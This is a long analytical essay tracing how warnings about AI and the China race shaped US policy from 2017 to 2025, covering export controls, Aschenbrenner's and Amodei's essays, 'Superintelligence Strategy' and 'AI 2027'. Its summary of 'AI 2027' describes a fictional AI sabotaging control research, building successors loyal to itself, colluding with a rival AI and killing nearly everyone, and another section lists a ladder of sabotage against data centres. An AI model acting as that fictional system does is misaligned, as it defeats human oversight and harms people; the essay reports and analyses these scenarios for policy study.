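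Americans who repeated these goals tended to drop the word "some". Eric Schmidt, then executive chairman of Google's parent company and head of a Pentagon advisory board, summed up the timetable at a conference that November. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), he said that the Chinese would have caught up by 2020 and that "By 2025, they will be better than us." A month later, CNAS's *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017), a commentary from a Washington think tank, said Beijing had announced that it would lead the world in AI by 2025. Probably nobody meant to mislead, since a partial goal for 2025 is harder to remember than a date for being overtaken.

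Schmidt's advice was mild compared with his forecast. He disliked the term "arms race", partly because AI is much more than a weapon, and he did not want to copy Chinese policies. He wanted more federal money for basic research, which the Trump administration had proposed to cut by $4.3 billion. He also wanted to admit talented foreigners, including Iranians kept out by its travel ban.

The plan's translators disagreed about how worrying it was. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers compared the plan to a "Santa's list" and thought it was aimed mostly at problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country. Paul Triolo and Graham Webster noted that a science ministry with waning influence had driven the plan, and that private companies were more likely to produce the advances. Elsa Kania took it more seriously. She pointed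 to its detailed research agenda, funding and provisions for sharing technology with the military, and thought China might surpass the United States. These views are compatible, since a government can want the same research to improve both health care and weapons.

In the same year, some intelligence officials heard a much stronger claim from Sam Altman, a co-founder of OpenAI. The New Yorker reported in 2026 that he had repeatedly told them that China had launched an "AGI Manhattan Project" and that OpenAI needed billions of dollars in government funding to keep up. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches humans across most cognitive work. Landymore reports in *OpenAI Staffers Horrified When Senior Leadership Hatched "Insane" Plan* that when officials pressed Altman for a source, he answered, "I've heard things." One official who looked into the claim concluded that it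 was only a sales pitch.

Landymore also describes a 2017 proposal by Greg Brockman, another OpenAI founder, to have world powers bid against each other for the company's technology. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, called it a prisoner's dilemma in which every country would feel it was dangerous not to pay. OpenAI dropped the idea after some employees threatened to quit. Both stories rest largely on people's recollections years later, although several people who recalled the bidding plan spoke under their own names. The pitch to the intelligence officials seems to have failed, and OpenAI did not get the billions.

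### The commission on AI

Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence (NSCAI) in 2018, and Schmidt became its chairman. VentureBeat's *National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence issues report* lists among its members the head of Oracle, the incoming head of Amazon, Microsoft's chief scientist and the head of AI at Google Cloud. The commission delivered its 756-page final report in March 2021. The members from Microsoft and Google abstained on two of its chapters because of perceived conflicts of interest.

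NSCAI concluded that the United States was not ready to compete or defend itself in the AI era. It warned that without action the country would probably lose its lead to China within a decade. Responsible Statecraft's *Forget regs, AI CEOs got a need for speed to 'beat China'* treats that warning as a declaration of an arms race. The commission called for an "AI-ready" Pentagon by 2025, far more federal research money and easier immigration for skilled researchers. It also supplied draft laws and executive orders to make its advice easy to use.

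The commission also worried about accidents and escalation, and *AI Commission Warns of Escalatory Dangers* (Klare, 2021) brought these concerns to the attention of arms control specialists. The commission asked the government to declare that only humans could authorise the use of nuclear weapons, and to press Russia and China to say the same.

The NSCAI's advice on chips was more cautious than its general tone, and it put innovation first. In *Technology Protection*, it argued that controls could slow a rival, but that too many could stifle American innovation and too few would give competitors unacceptable access. Its more detailed *Blueprint for Action* recommended targeting the machines that make advanced chips, above all lithography equipment, which prints circuits onto silicon. China could not make the best of these machines, and the leading suppliers were in the Netherlands and Japan.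 The commission therefore wanted the United States to agree with both countries to refuse nearly all licences to sell them to China.

For AI chips themselves, the commission proposed much weaker controls. American companies could keep selling them to China if they certified that the chips would not be used for human rights abuses such as mass surveillance, and reported their sales to the Commerce Department every quarter. The commission thought "sweeping controls on general-use semiconductors" would substantially damage the American chip industry.

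### From the commission to the chip controls

On 7 October 2022 the Commerce Department used export controls to restrict sales to China of advanced AI chips, components for supercomputers and equipment for making advanced chips. *A Seismic Shift*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, calls this the most expansive export control action in decades. CSIS's *Choking off China’s Access to the Future of AI* explains that the controls stopped the chip designers Nvidia and AMD from selling their best AI chips to Chinese customers.

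| Subject | Commission's advice, March 2021 | Government policy, autumn 2022 |
|---|---|---|
| Chipmaking machines | Refuse licences for the best lithography machines, together with the Netherlands and Japan | Restricted a wider range of American machines, before those allies had agreed |
| Advanced AI chips | Allow sales, with certification and quarterly reports | Blocked sales of the most powerful chips |
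| Size of the American lead | Two generations of chips | As large as possible |
| Ordinary chips | Avoid sweeping controls | Left most sales alone |

Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had announced the change shown in the third row three weeks earlier. He said the old policy of staying a couple of generations ahead no longer suited the times, and that the country must keep "as large of a lead as possible". He was speaking at a summit of the Special Competitive Studies Project, which Schmidt had founded to carry on the commission's work (Steinfeld 2025). Eighteen months before the speech, the commission had proposed the goal he rejected.

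This is partial capture at most. On AI chips, the government went further than the commission advised and didn't wait for the allies, but it kept to the commission's clearest limit. One analyst estimated in an interview with The Wire China that the rule touched only about a percentage point of world chip sales, though he thought its logic broke with past policy. In August 2022 Congress also provided about $52 billion for American chip manufacturing, much as the commission had wanted. But it dropped a proposal to make green cards easier to get for foreigners with science doctorates, so Schmidt's 2017 request for money fared better than his request about people.

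The best evidence of influence is the movement of staff. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, citing WIRED, traces the key work on the controls to a few people who had overlapped at the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University institute, and in the White House science office. Jason Matheny founded the institute, sat on Schmidt's commission and joined the White House in 2021. Tarun Chhabra, Ben Buchanan and Saif Khan went from the institute to White House jobs on technology. Khan had co-written a 2020 paper on keeping China dependent on democracies for advanced chips.

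These well-documented moves show that people who favoured restricting China's access to chip technology were in a position to write the policy, but they aren't evidence that the commission's report persuaded anyone. Khan's paper came before the report, and in 2020 the Trump administration had already shown that Washington could cut off a Chinese company, Huawei, from chips made abroad with American tools. The ban on AI chips could not have come from the commission's chapter, which doesn't include one. The report probably did more to establish the diagnosis in Congress, where, according to The Wire China's *Walling Off China* (2025), members of both parties cheered the controls and Republicans wanted more.

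It is also unclear how much the 2022 controls were motivated by fear of AGI. In Transformer's view, that fear was part of the reason, but it also reports that senior officials became much more concerned about AGI after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, a month after the rule. The published case for the controls was mostly about supercomputers and weapons.

China responded by limiting exports of minerals that the chip industry needs, beginning with gallium and germanium in 2023. In October 2023 the Commerce Department tightened its rules to close loopholes, as CSIS's *Where the Chips Fall* describes. By then each government could justify new restrictions by citing the other's most recent ones.

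### One sentence on extinction

Meanwhile, a different warning had reached governments. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of human extinction from AI should be "a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers and executives signed it, including Altman, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

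The organisers kept the sentence short so that people who disagreed about almost everything else could sign it. As a result, it gave no odds, date or policy. The New Atlantis cites it alongside a 2022 survey in which the median expert put the chance of extinction, or of a similarly permanent loss of human power, from a failure to control AI at 10 percent. A signatory could have meant 1 percent, 10 percent or 50 percent. Sherman Kent met a similar problem in 1951, when colleagues who had agreed on the phrase "serious possibility" turned out to mean very different odds by it.

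Governments responded to the concern. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers of the most powerful models to report their safety tests to the government. In November Britain held a summit at Bletchley Park, where the United States and China both signed a declaration acknowledging that AI could cause catastrophic harm. The statement on extinction risk was at most one cause among several, since ChatGPT and GPT-4 had alarmed officials before it appeared and Biden's staff were already negotiating with the companies. Still, officials who took it up mostly did roughly what it suggested, and they continued to treat the risk as a global one at least through the Bletchley summit.

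*The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner 2024) contrasts the labs' early talk of benefits for all humanity with a July 2024 Washington Post article by Altman, who had signed the 2023 statement. In it he presented the future of AI as a contest between democratic and authoritarian countries and asked for a large build-out of infrastructure. Werner is right about the change of emphasis, but she leaves out that Altman also wanted continued dialogue with China and international norms on safety. His position is compatible with the 2023 statement, which does not forbid racing. Someone who accepts its warning about the danger of AI can still argue that a friendly country should build it first.

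### Aschenbrenner's essay

Leopold Aschenbrenner made that argument in "Situational Awareness", an essay of about 165 pages that he published in June 2024. He had worked at OpenAI on methods for controlling superintelligence (AI that far exceeds humans across most cognitive work) until the company dismissed him that April.

The essay's argument is roughly as follows. The computing power behind AI models and the efficiency of their algorithms had both grown steadily for years. If those trends continued, models could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Companies could then run a very large number of these models at once and make a decade of progress in about a year. The result would be superintelligence and a military advantage great enough to overwhelm a rival's defences, possibly including its nuclear forces. China could still win by building power stations and data centres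 faster, or by stealing the results from American labs, which guarded their secrets badly.

He wanted the United States to build vast computing clusters and power supplies, at home or in closely allied countries. He also wanted labs to protect their research against foreign intelligence services, which he thought they could not do without the government's help. He expected the government to take charge of the work by 2027 or 2028, because he considered a startup unfit to handle such a technology.

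He also wanted the United States to lead by a year or two, rather than a month or two, so that it could slow down when the work became dangerous. Nobody yet knew how to control a system much smarter than its makers, and he feared that a close race would leave no time to find out. Once China could see that it had lost, he thought Washington should offer it a share of the peaceful benefits and a promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of the technology.

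| Part of the comparison | Extinction statement, 2023 | "Situational Awareness", 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | AI might cause human extinction | Superintelligence may come soon and decide the balance of power |
| Recommendation | Make reducing the risk a global priority | Win the race, secure the labs, start a government project, keep a margin for safety |
| Ruled out | Nothing | Leaving the work to private labs, or racing with no time to spare |
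| What officials did by the end of 2024 | Reporting rules, safety institutes, a summit with China | Backed faster building and some help with lab security |

The race with China was the easiest part of the warnings for officials to adopt. The White House set up a task force on data centres in September 2024, and in October Biden signed a national security memorandum that made American leadership in AI an explicit aim. It also directed intelligence agencies to help protect AI companies from foreign spies, which is close to one of Aschenbrenner's requests, but it set no compulsory security standard. The government's AI Safety Institute would test new models if companies volunteered them. No official proposed reserving part of the American lead for safety work.

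None of this shows that the essay moved the administration, which had been working on the memorandum since the previous autumn. If officials did use the essay, they kept its main advice and dropped a condition. Aschenbrenner did recommend the race, but partly because it would gain time for safety. A government that races without planning to use that time has accepted his conclusion without one of his main reasons for it. He made the condition easier to drop by titling one chapter "The Free World Must Prevail", since the need for a safety margin is harder to convey in a headline.

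His worry about a close race has some support. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviews 43 studies that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. In one of them, a model by Stafford and colleagues, closely matched competitors were particularly dangerous. But a country may not obtain a wide lead by announcing that it wants one, because its rival will also hear the announcement and may respond.

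### Amodei's entente

In October 2024 Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, published "Machines of Loving Grace", an essay mostly about what AI could do for medicine, mental health and poor countries. In its section on peace and government, he wrote that he saw no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy by itself, and that people who wanted that result would have to work for it.

Amodei proposed an "entente strategy", an idea that Transformer says he credited to a draft from the RAND research institute. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear lead in powerful AI, even a temporary one, by securing its supply chain, building quickly, and blocking or delaying its adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. It would use AI to gain military superiority, and would offer the benefits of AI to a widening group of countries that supported its strategy of promoting democracy.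 Amodei compared this offer to Atoms for Peace, Eisenhower's programme for sharing civilian nuclear technology. He hoped that the most hostile governments would eventually be isolated, and would prefer to stop competing and take the same bargain.

Transformer summarises Amodei's entente proposal as asking authoritarian countries to convert to liberal democracy or face a superior military. That is a little harsher than what Amodei wrote, because he asked most countries for support and asked adversaries to give up the competition. A Chinese official might not see much difference, however. Hatz describes a study finding that Moscow rejected the American plan for international control of atomic energy after the Second World War because it seemed to lock in American dominance. The entente also seems to lock in American dominance.

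The physicist Max Tegmark objected on other grounds that month. He argued that the coalition could not win such a race because nobody knew how to control the AI it would produce. Amodei had long taken that danger seriously and had signed the extinction statement. The two disagreed about whether a lead would help to solve the control problem, as Amodei and Aschenbrenner thought, or whether pursuing one would use up the time needed to solve it.

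The export controls Amodei supported already existed when he wrote, so he was endorsing a policy and asking for more of it. The government had no policy of sharing AI's benefits with other countries on anything like the scale he described.

### A Manhattan Project for AGI

On 19 November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, a panel that Congress created in 2000 to report on relations with China, listed artificial general intelligence (AGI) first among its annual recommendations. It asked Congress to fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" an AGI capability. Under the proposal, the government would sign broad multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data centre companies, and the defence secretary would give AI equipment the highest priority rating, which puts orders for it ahead of others.

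The commission's recommendation resembled the wartime Manhattan Project mainly in name. The government ran that project itself, in secret and under military command, while the commission described a programme of contracts for private companies. Aschenbrenner's version was closer to the original. The commission's recommendation contained nothing on lab security, control of the resulting systems, or any later deal with Beijing.

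Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that China was racing towards AGI. He also advised the chief executive of Palantir, which sells AI to the military. The journalist Garrison Lovely responded the next day that the commission was calling for a militarised race on threadbare evidence. There is plenty of evidence of Chinese investment in AI and of the army's interest in it, but in 2024 the public record offered little to support the narrower claim that China had a state programme to build AGI. In April 2023 the Politburo had called for attention to the development of "general artificial intelligence", but the Chinese term can also mean general-purpose AI. The same sentence asked officials to guard against the risks.

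The analogy with the Manhattan Project should have made people more careful. American scientists began that project out of fear of a German bomb, and work continued even after Allied investigators found in late 1944 that Germany was nowhere near having one. Even sympathetic writers saw practical difficulties with a new version. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), which draws on interviews with more than 100 specialists on how to build and protect such a programme, warns that it would not be easy and could fail.

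Aschenbrenner's essay may have influenced the commission, since it appeared five months before the commission's proposal and had many readers in Washington. But no public record shows a commissioner taking the idea from him, and the parts most distinctive to him are missing from the commission's version. A common source or general talk would explain the overlap just as well. *America's Superintelligence Project* notes that people in Silicon Valley had discussed a Manhattan Project for years before Aschenbrenner brought the idea to a wider public, and Altman had used the phrase in 2017. It is also the first comparison most Americans would think of. The commission had held its hearing on emerging technologies in February, before the essay came out.

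Congress did not create the programme, though the Trump administration later compared its Genesis Mission, a project on AI for science, to the Manhattan Project. Three days before the commission reported, Biden and Xi Jinping had agreed in Lima that humans should keep control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. Schmidt's commission had asked for such a statement in 2021. The agreement came more than three years later and received far less attention, but it is a clear case of a government following the cautious part of a warning.

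### Who wanted the race

Transformer argues that AI companies persuaded Washington that it was in a race with China. Describing AI development as a contest one country must win gave them an argument for whatever they needed. Mark Zuckerberg told the Senate in 2018 that restricting innovation in areas such as facial recognition would leave Americans behind Chinese competitors. Palantir and Scale AI warned about China while selling AI to the Pentagon, whose AI budget request rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024. In 2024 opponents of SB 1047, a California bill that would have required safety tests for powerful models, warned that it would "let China take the lead on AI". According to Responsible Statecraft, the investor Marc Andreessen has said that officials who favoured regulation changed their tone once he brought up China.

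The money and the quotations are real, and they show that companies used the alarm. It is harder to establish that companies created it. Many of the officials who wrote the 2022 controls came from universities and think tanks. Open Philanthropy, a foundation concerned with catastrophic risks, had funded the Georgetown institute and is also Transformer's main funder, as the publication discloses. Nvidia, which had more at stake than almost anyone, opposed the controls and lost sales because of them. Companies wanted different policies, and race framing was useful for restricting trade with China, buying more military AI and blocking safety laws at home.

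Those who think the rivalry is real can cite the Chinese government's statements from 2017. CSIS's *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* says Beijing was trying to end its dependence on foreign chipmaking equipment long before Washington expanded its export controls. Even Werner, who blames the labs for escalating the rhetoric, believes AI is too powerful to let rivals gain the advantage. On this view, officials would have worried about Chinese AI regardless of who paid for the advertisements.

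Transformer's strongest reply is that Chinese planners mostly treated AI as something like electricity, to be spread through factories and public services. The state had not pooled the country's computing power, as a serious attempt at AGI would seem to require. Several Chinese companies said they wanted AGI but had much less to spend on it. Graham Webster, who helped translate the 2017 plan, saw little in Chinese discussion of "that kind of epic, messianic narrative" about AGI.

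This weakens the case for a Manhattan Project more than the case for export controls, since a country can use advanced chips for weapons without aiming at AGI. The situation could also change. Werner fears that Chinese leaders will come to believe what American labs say about the stakes, and either race in earnest or try to stop the leading country, perhaps by moving against Taiwan, where most advanced chips are made. She cites China's $47.5 billion chip fund of May 2024 as part of its response to the controls, but it was the third such fund in a decade. The first dates from 2014, eight years before the controls and three before the AI plan.

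## AI strategy documents in Washington, 2025

### The DeepSeek shock

On 20 January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a model that works through a problem in writing before it answers. It came close to OpenAI's best public model on mathematics and coding, and anyone could download it. DeepSeek had put the cost of the final training run for the underlying model at about $5.6 million. The figure excluded staff, earlier experiments and the price of the chips, but it was still surprisingly low. On 27 January Nvidia lost nearly $600 billion in market value, and President Trump, a week into his second term, called R1 a wake-up call for American industry.

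The investor Marc Andreessen called DeepSeek's R1 model AI's Sputnik moment. Sputnik had made the Gaither panel's warning easier to believe in 1957, and R1 did the same for several warnings at once, with different policy recommendations.

David Sacks, the White House adviser on AI, used DeepSeek's R1 model to argue against regulation. According to Transformer, he said it proved Trump right to revoke Biden's 2023 order on AI, which had "hamstrung American AI companies without asking whether China would do the same". But the Republican platform had promised the revocation the previous summer, and Trump carried it out on the day DeepSeek released R1, so the model gave officials a new reason for a decision they had already made. "Hamstrung" was also a strong word for an order whose main requirement for developers was to report their safety tests.

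Export controls split people along other lines. Opponents argued that Chinese engineers had learned to do more with fewer chips, so the controls had failed or even backfired. Dario Amodei of Anthropic answered within days that DeepSeek's R1 was in line with the usual fall in training costs, and that the controls now mattered more because the next generation of models would need far more chips. DeepSeek had trained on the H800, which Nvidia designed to comply with the 2022 limits and the Commerce Department restricted a year later. DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, had told a Chinese interviewer in 2024 that his problem was the ban on advanced chips, not money. Because he said this before R1 made the subject contentious, it is fairly good evidence that the controls hurt, though it reveals little about how long they could keep China behind.

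### The case against a Manhattan Project

The day after Trump's inauguration, Alexandr Wang, the chief executive of Scale AI, ran a full-page advertisement in the Washington Post telling the president that "America Must Win the AI War". In March he published a paper with Dan Hendrycks and Eric Schmidt that rejected the most ambitious plan for winning that war. Hendrycks's Center for AI Safety had organised the 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI, and Schmidt had chaired the commission on AI that reported in 2021.

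In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) warned of danger from rival states, from terrorists who might use AI to make pathogens or attack power grids, and from AI systems that people could no longer control. Much of their argument depends on an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems design their own successors without human help. Like Aschenbrenner, they thought this could fit a decade of progress into a year. Their example was a developer running 10,000 copies of a system that does world-class research at 100 times human speed. They thought that people who ran such a recursion at full speed would probably lose control.

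A government might try it anyway and, if it succeeded, might gain a "strategic monopoly", power great enough to make its rivals' nuclear weapons useless. Before the first atomic test, the physicist Arthur Compton set three in a million as the highest acceptable chance of igniting the atmosphere. Hendrycks and his co-authors feared that officials in an AI race would accept a 10 percent or greater chance of disaster.

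*Superintelligence Strategy* rejects three policies that had supporters in 2025. It argues that terrorists would get dangerous tools if the government left developers alone. It also argues that a voluntary pause would fail, because armed forces want the abilities that would trigger it and nobody could check that others had stopped. It objects most to the Manhattan Project for AGI that a congressional commission recommended in November 2024. According to the paper, satellites could watch such a project, missiles could reach it, and Chinese citizens would make up a large share of its researchers. China also would not wait for the United States to dominate it or lose control of the AI, the paper argues. It describes the project as a desert compound, although the commission had proposed contracts with private companies.

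### How deterrence by sabotage is supposed to work

Instead of a race, *Superintelligence Strategy* proposed "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", a name that echoes the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. The paper argues that if one state starts a project to build superintelligence, its rival is in danger whether the project succeeds or goes out of control, so the rival has a reason to disable it. The rival also has the means, because data centres are large and fragile and depend on cooling and electricity. Burying a data centre would take three to five times as long as building it normally and could raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and the rival could sabotage the construction. The first state should therefore expect to lose its investment, which gives it good reason not to start.

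Hendrycks and colleagues sketched a ladder of measures, from the mildest to the most dangerous:

1. Spying on developers' messages, devices and offices.
2. Secret damage to a training run, such as corrupting the model or making chips fail more often.
3. Open cyberattacks on data centres or the power plants that supply them.
4. Military strikes on the same targets.
5. Threats or attacks against things unrelated to AI.

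"Superintelligence Strategy" argued that the great powers were already in a standoff in which each could sabotage the others' AI projects, even if they did not recognise it. To keep the standoff stable, it recommended that governments tell each other how they would escalate, build data centres far from cities, and improve their cyber weapons so that nobody would need to use missiles. It also recommended letting inspectors distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary services. These inspectors might be AI systems that reveal only whether a site complies. The paper predicted that the threat of sabotage would make states readier to accept inspection, and it did not favour a standoff lasting decades.

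*Superintelligence Strategy* compares the threat of sabotaging a rival's AI projects to nuclear deterrence, but the analogy has problems. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation for an attack, which is usually unmistakable. Sabotage would punish gradual progress in data centers that also run chatbots, and it is not obvious when that progress becomes intolerable. The paper lists this among the hard problems it leaves open. It also calls for each side's readiness to sabotage to be common knowledge, while recommending methods that leave few traces. Since large training runs often go wrong on their own, a government could mistake a bug for an attack or miss a real one.

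In *Defense, Tech Leaders Warn AI Could Unleash A New Cold War*, Hendrycks told the Daily Caller News Foundation that the aim was a credible threat, and that the ability to launch cyberattacks on data centres should serve "as a deterrent". He also opposed cutting off all of China's access to AI chips, arguing that China might then invade Taiwan to keep the United States from holding its advantage. He wanted to keep chips from terrorists and criminals, and thought Washington might even work with Beijing on that.

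By his account, national security officials were receptive because they easily understood that a system able to cure diseases could also create them. But an author is not the best judge of how his own work is received, and officials can agree that AI has military uses without agreeing to deter by sabotage. A government could also adopt the doctrine's cyber weapons without its inspections. The Trump administration had not publicly adopted the doctrine by the end of 2025, so it could not be said to have done this.

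### A scenario with two endings

In April a small group led by Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, published *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025), a month-by-month story about the next few years. They wrote that it was "not a recommendation or exhortation" and that they were aiming for accuracy. They had run about 25 tabletop exercises and collected comments from more than 100 people. The blogger Scott Alexander rewrote their drafts to make them more readable.

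In the story, a fictional American company called OpenBrain uses its AI systems to speed up AI research, and by early 2026 they make its progress on algorithms 50 percent faster. In early 2027, as the systems come close to writing all the company's code, China steals a copy of one. That August the White House concludes that it must keep going or lose catastrophically to China. It tightens chip controls and asks the Pentagon for a plan to strike Chinese data centres. Chinese diplomats, whose country is behind in AI, propose arms control without success.

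Then OpenBrain's staff find signs that their newest system is sabotaging research meant to keep it under control. Someone leaks the evidence to the *New York Times*, and a committee of company and government officials votes on whether to slow down. In one ending, OpenBrain carries on. The AI builds successors loyal to itself, negotiates a sham treaty with its equally disloyal Chinese counterpart, waits until robots can run the economy, and in 2030 kills nearly everyone with a biological weapon. In the other ending, OpenBrain pauses for a few months and switches to a safer design, which works.

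Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, said in AXRP's podcast interview *50* (2026) that the group wrote the hopeful ending partly to show what success might look like and partly to avoid seeming more certain of disaster than they were. They had tried to write a more robust version, in which people had much longer than a few months to solve the problem, but could not make the international politics believable. *Thoughts on AI 2027*, a commentary from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, calls the race ending the only realistic path and finds "wildly optimistic miracles" in the alternative. The scenario therefore warned readers about the race without giving them a dependable way to avoid it.

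### What happened to the date

AI 2027 presents its story as one of many possible futures and says that its forecasts are much less certain after 2026. It also says that the leap from automated coding to superintelligence could go about five times faster or slower than described. Co-author Eli Lifland recalled giving perhaps a 10 or 20 percent chance that the AI would have the particular goals it has in the story. He put the chance that a hostile superintelligence would kill all humans at less than half.

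AI 2027 was named for the year its authors thought the most likely single year for AGI, but their medians, the dates by which they thought it as likely as not, were later. Kokotajlo's was 2028 when they published. In November 2025 they added a note to the front page explaining this. Lifland conceded that the title had helped to fix readers' attention on 2027, and that some were annoyed to learn it was not the group's median. Nitze had made a similar complaint about people who took 1954 in NSC-68 as a forecast of war, although that year was not in the document's title.

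After critics found faults in the model behind the forecasts, the group built a new one, and around the end of 2025 Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved to about 2030 and Lifland's to about 2035. Newspapers reported this as a retreat. In January 2026 the group wrote, in the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*, that several articles contained substantial errors, including one in the *Guardian* that said a leading expert had delayed the date of AI's possible destruction of humanity. By April the forecast dates were moving earlier. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved Kokotajlo's median for the point at which a leading company would rather lose its human programmers than its AI ones from late 2029 to mid-2028. The summer revision, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, shortened the forecasts slightly more.

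The group later gave the advice that *AI 2027* had left out. Rodriguez and Cox describe its sequel, *AI 2040*, in which the United States and China agree to ban runaway self-improvement and verify the ban, so that superintelligence arrives only in 2040. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the group now openly recommended a "verified slowdown". By then, fifteen months after *AI 2027* appeared, many of its most important readers had already drawn their own conclusions.

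### What Vance and members of Congress took from the warnings

On 15 May 2025 the *New York Times* published *An Interview with the Herald of the Apocalypse* (Douthat 2025), Ross Douthat's interview with Kokotajlo. A few days later Douthat spoke to Vice President JD Vance in Rome. Vance said that he had read "the paper of the guy that you had on". When Douthat asked whether the government could pause if AI seemed to be getting out of control, Vance said he did not know, because China might not pause too and Americans could then find themselves "enslaved to P.R.C.-mediated A.I."

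Vance's interview is unusually direct evidence that a warning reached a senior official, but its effect on him is less clear. The White House in *AI 2027* gives the same reason as Vance for pressing on. He might have taken the idea of a race from *AI 2027* and left the rest, or he might simply have reasoned as the paper predicted a politician would. He had held similar views before it appeared, and had told a summit in Paris in February that too much regulation could kill the industry. Elsewhere in the interview he expected fairly slow change, with truck drivers sleeping more and earning more, so he had evidently not accepted the paper's timetable.

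In *AI #117*, the blogger thezvi read Vance's answer as an opening bid from a man who might support a pause if China joined it, and thought it better than he had expected. That is a fair reading, since American officials had talked for years about beating China in technology and Vance did not laugh at the question. But he treated the choice as one between stopping alone and not stopping. He did not mention a third possibility in the scenario, a treaty that China wants and Washington neglects.

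Some members of Congress had come to worry about American AI as well as Chinese AI. On 25 June, the House committee on competition with the Chinese Communist Party held a hearing on why American AI must lead. Jill Tokuda, a Democrat from Hawaii, asked whether any country that lost control of its AI, including the United States, might create an independent actor that the whole world would have to face. Raja Krishnamoorthi, the committee's senior Democrat, wanted companies to hold back advanced AI, American or Chinese, until it was known to be safe, and said he was drafting a bill on AGI. Both were responding to witnesses at the hearing, and there is no clear sign that either took the point from *AI 2027*.

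The comparison used for earlier warnings gives these results for the two documents.

| Part of the comparison | "Superintelligence Strategy" | "AI 2027" |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | A bid for superintelligence could end in loss of control or provoke an attack | AI may soon automate AI research, and a close race would tempt officials to ignore danger signs |
| Recommendation | Deter such bids by threat of sabotage, keep AI from terrorists, compete in chips and military AI | None in the 2025 text |
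| Ruled out | A Manhattan Project for superintelligence, a hands-off policy, a voluntary pause | Nothing, though one ending shows a race killing almost everyone |
| What officials did by the end of 2025 | Promoted chipmaking and military AI, considered tracking chips, used Manhattan Project language | Cited the race as a reason to doubt a pause |

Neither case amounts to capture. Nobody used the alarm in "Superintelligence Strategy" to justify a project the paper opposed, and much of what officials adopted was already policy when it was published. *AI 2027* gave no advice for officials to depart from. It described a race so vividly that others accused it of encouraging that race. A guest on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution (*Nathan Goes to China #3*) argues that *AI 2027* and Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness" help to bring about the race they describe. They may have influenced some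 readers that way, but Schmidt was predicting that China would overtake the United States in AI eight years before *AI 2027* was published.

### The AI Action Plan

Three days after taking office, Trump signed an order making American "dominance" in AI an official aim and asking for a plan to achieve it. The White House received about 10,000 public comments. Transformer notes that OpenAI mentioned China more than 30 times in its comment, and gave competition with China as a reason to build data centres faster and loosen copyright rules on training data.

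On 23 July the administration published "Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan", which recommended more than 90 actions. It opened with the claim that the United States was in "a race to achieve global dominance" in AI, and compared this to the space race. Sacks and the science adviser Michael Kratsios, a former Scale AI executive, were among those who wrote it. The plan used "dominance" mainly to mean market share, and argued that the country with the largest AI ecosystem would set the world's standards and collect the economic and military benefits.

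Most of the plan's actions concerned building and selling AI. Agencies were to speed up permits for data centres, chip factories and power supplies, open federal land to them, buy more AI for the armed forces, and help American companies export complete packages of chips, models and software. The plan included no new funding, but it suggested steering existing federal AI funds away from states with burdensome AI laws.

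In May the House had already passed a stronger measure, a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws. Supporters warned that a patchwork of state rules would help China. The Senate voted 99 to 1 on 1 July to remove the ban. In December Trump tried again to block state AI laws, with an executive order that told the Justice Department to challenge them in court.

The plan kept more of the safety work than its opening suggests:

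- The government's testing centre would evaluate the most advanced models for dangers such as help with cyberattacks and with biological or chemical weapons. It would also examine Chinese models.
- Agencies would fund research on how AI systems reach their results and how to control them, because even their developers often cannot explain what they do.
- Institutions with federal research funding would have to order synthetic DNA from suppliers that screen customers.
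- The Commerce Department would look at chips that can report their own location, to catch smuggling.

Hendrycks and his co-authors had asked for screening and for chips that report their location, although others had proposed both first. The testing centre was Biden's AI Safety Institute, which the Commerce Department had renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June. The commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, said at the time that its standards would no longer limit innovators. Testing remained voluntary, as it had been under Biden, but companies no longer had to report their own tests to the government.

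A reader who stopped at the first page would have misjudged the plan, much as readers misjudged the Long Telegram. This time, however, the first page's emphasis was deliberate, and the president repeated it.

### The Genesis Mission

On 24 November Trump signed an order launching the Genesis Mission. The order described a race for "global technology dominance" and called for a national effort comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project. Chris Wright, the energy secretary, had been calling AI the next Manhattan Project since the spring.

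The order told the Energy Department to connect the supercomputers and data of its national laboratories, train AI models on them, and use the models to design and run scientific experiments in fields such as fusion, biotechnology, critical minerals and semiconductors. The department had 60 days to list at least 20 problems and 270 days to show that the system could work on one of them. In December it signed agreements with 24 organisations, among them OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Nvidia. The order provided no new money. Its safeguards covered classified data, cybersecurity and who could use the system, and it set no goal of building AGI or superintelligence.

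| | Commission's proposal, November 2024 | Genesis Mission, November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Acquire AGI before China | Faster scientific discovery |
| Who does the work | Private companies under long government contracts | National laboratories with company partners |
| Funding | Congress to provide it | Whatever Congress had provided or would provide |
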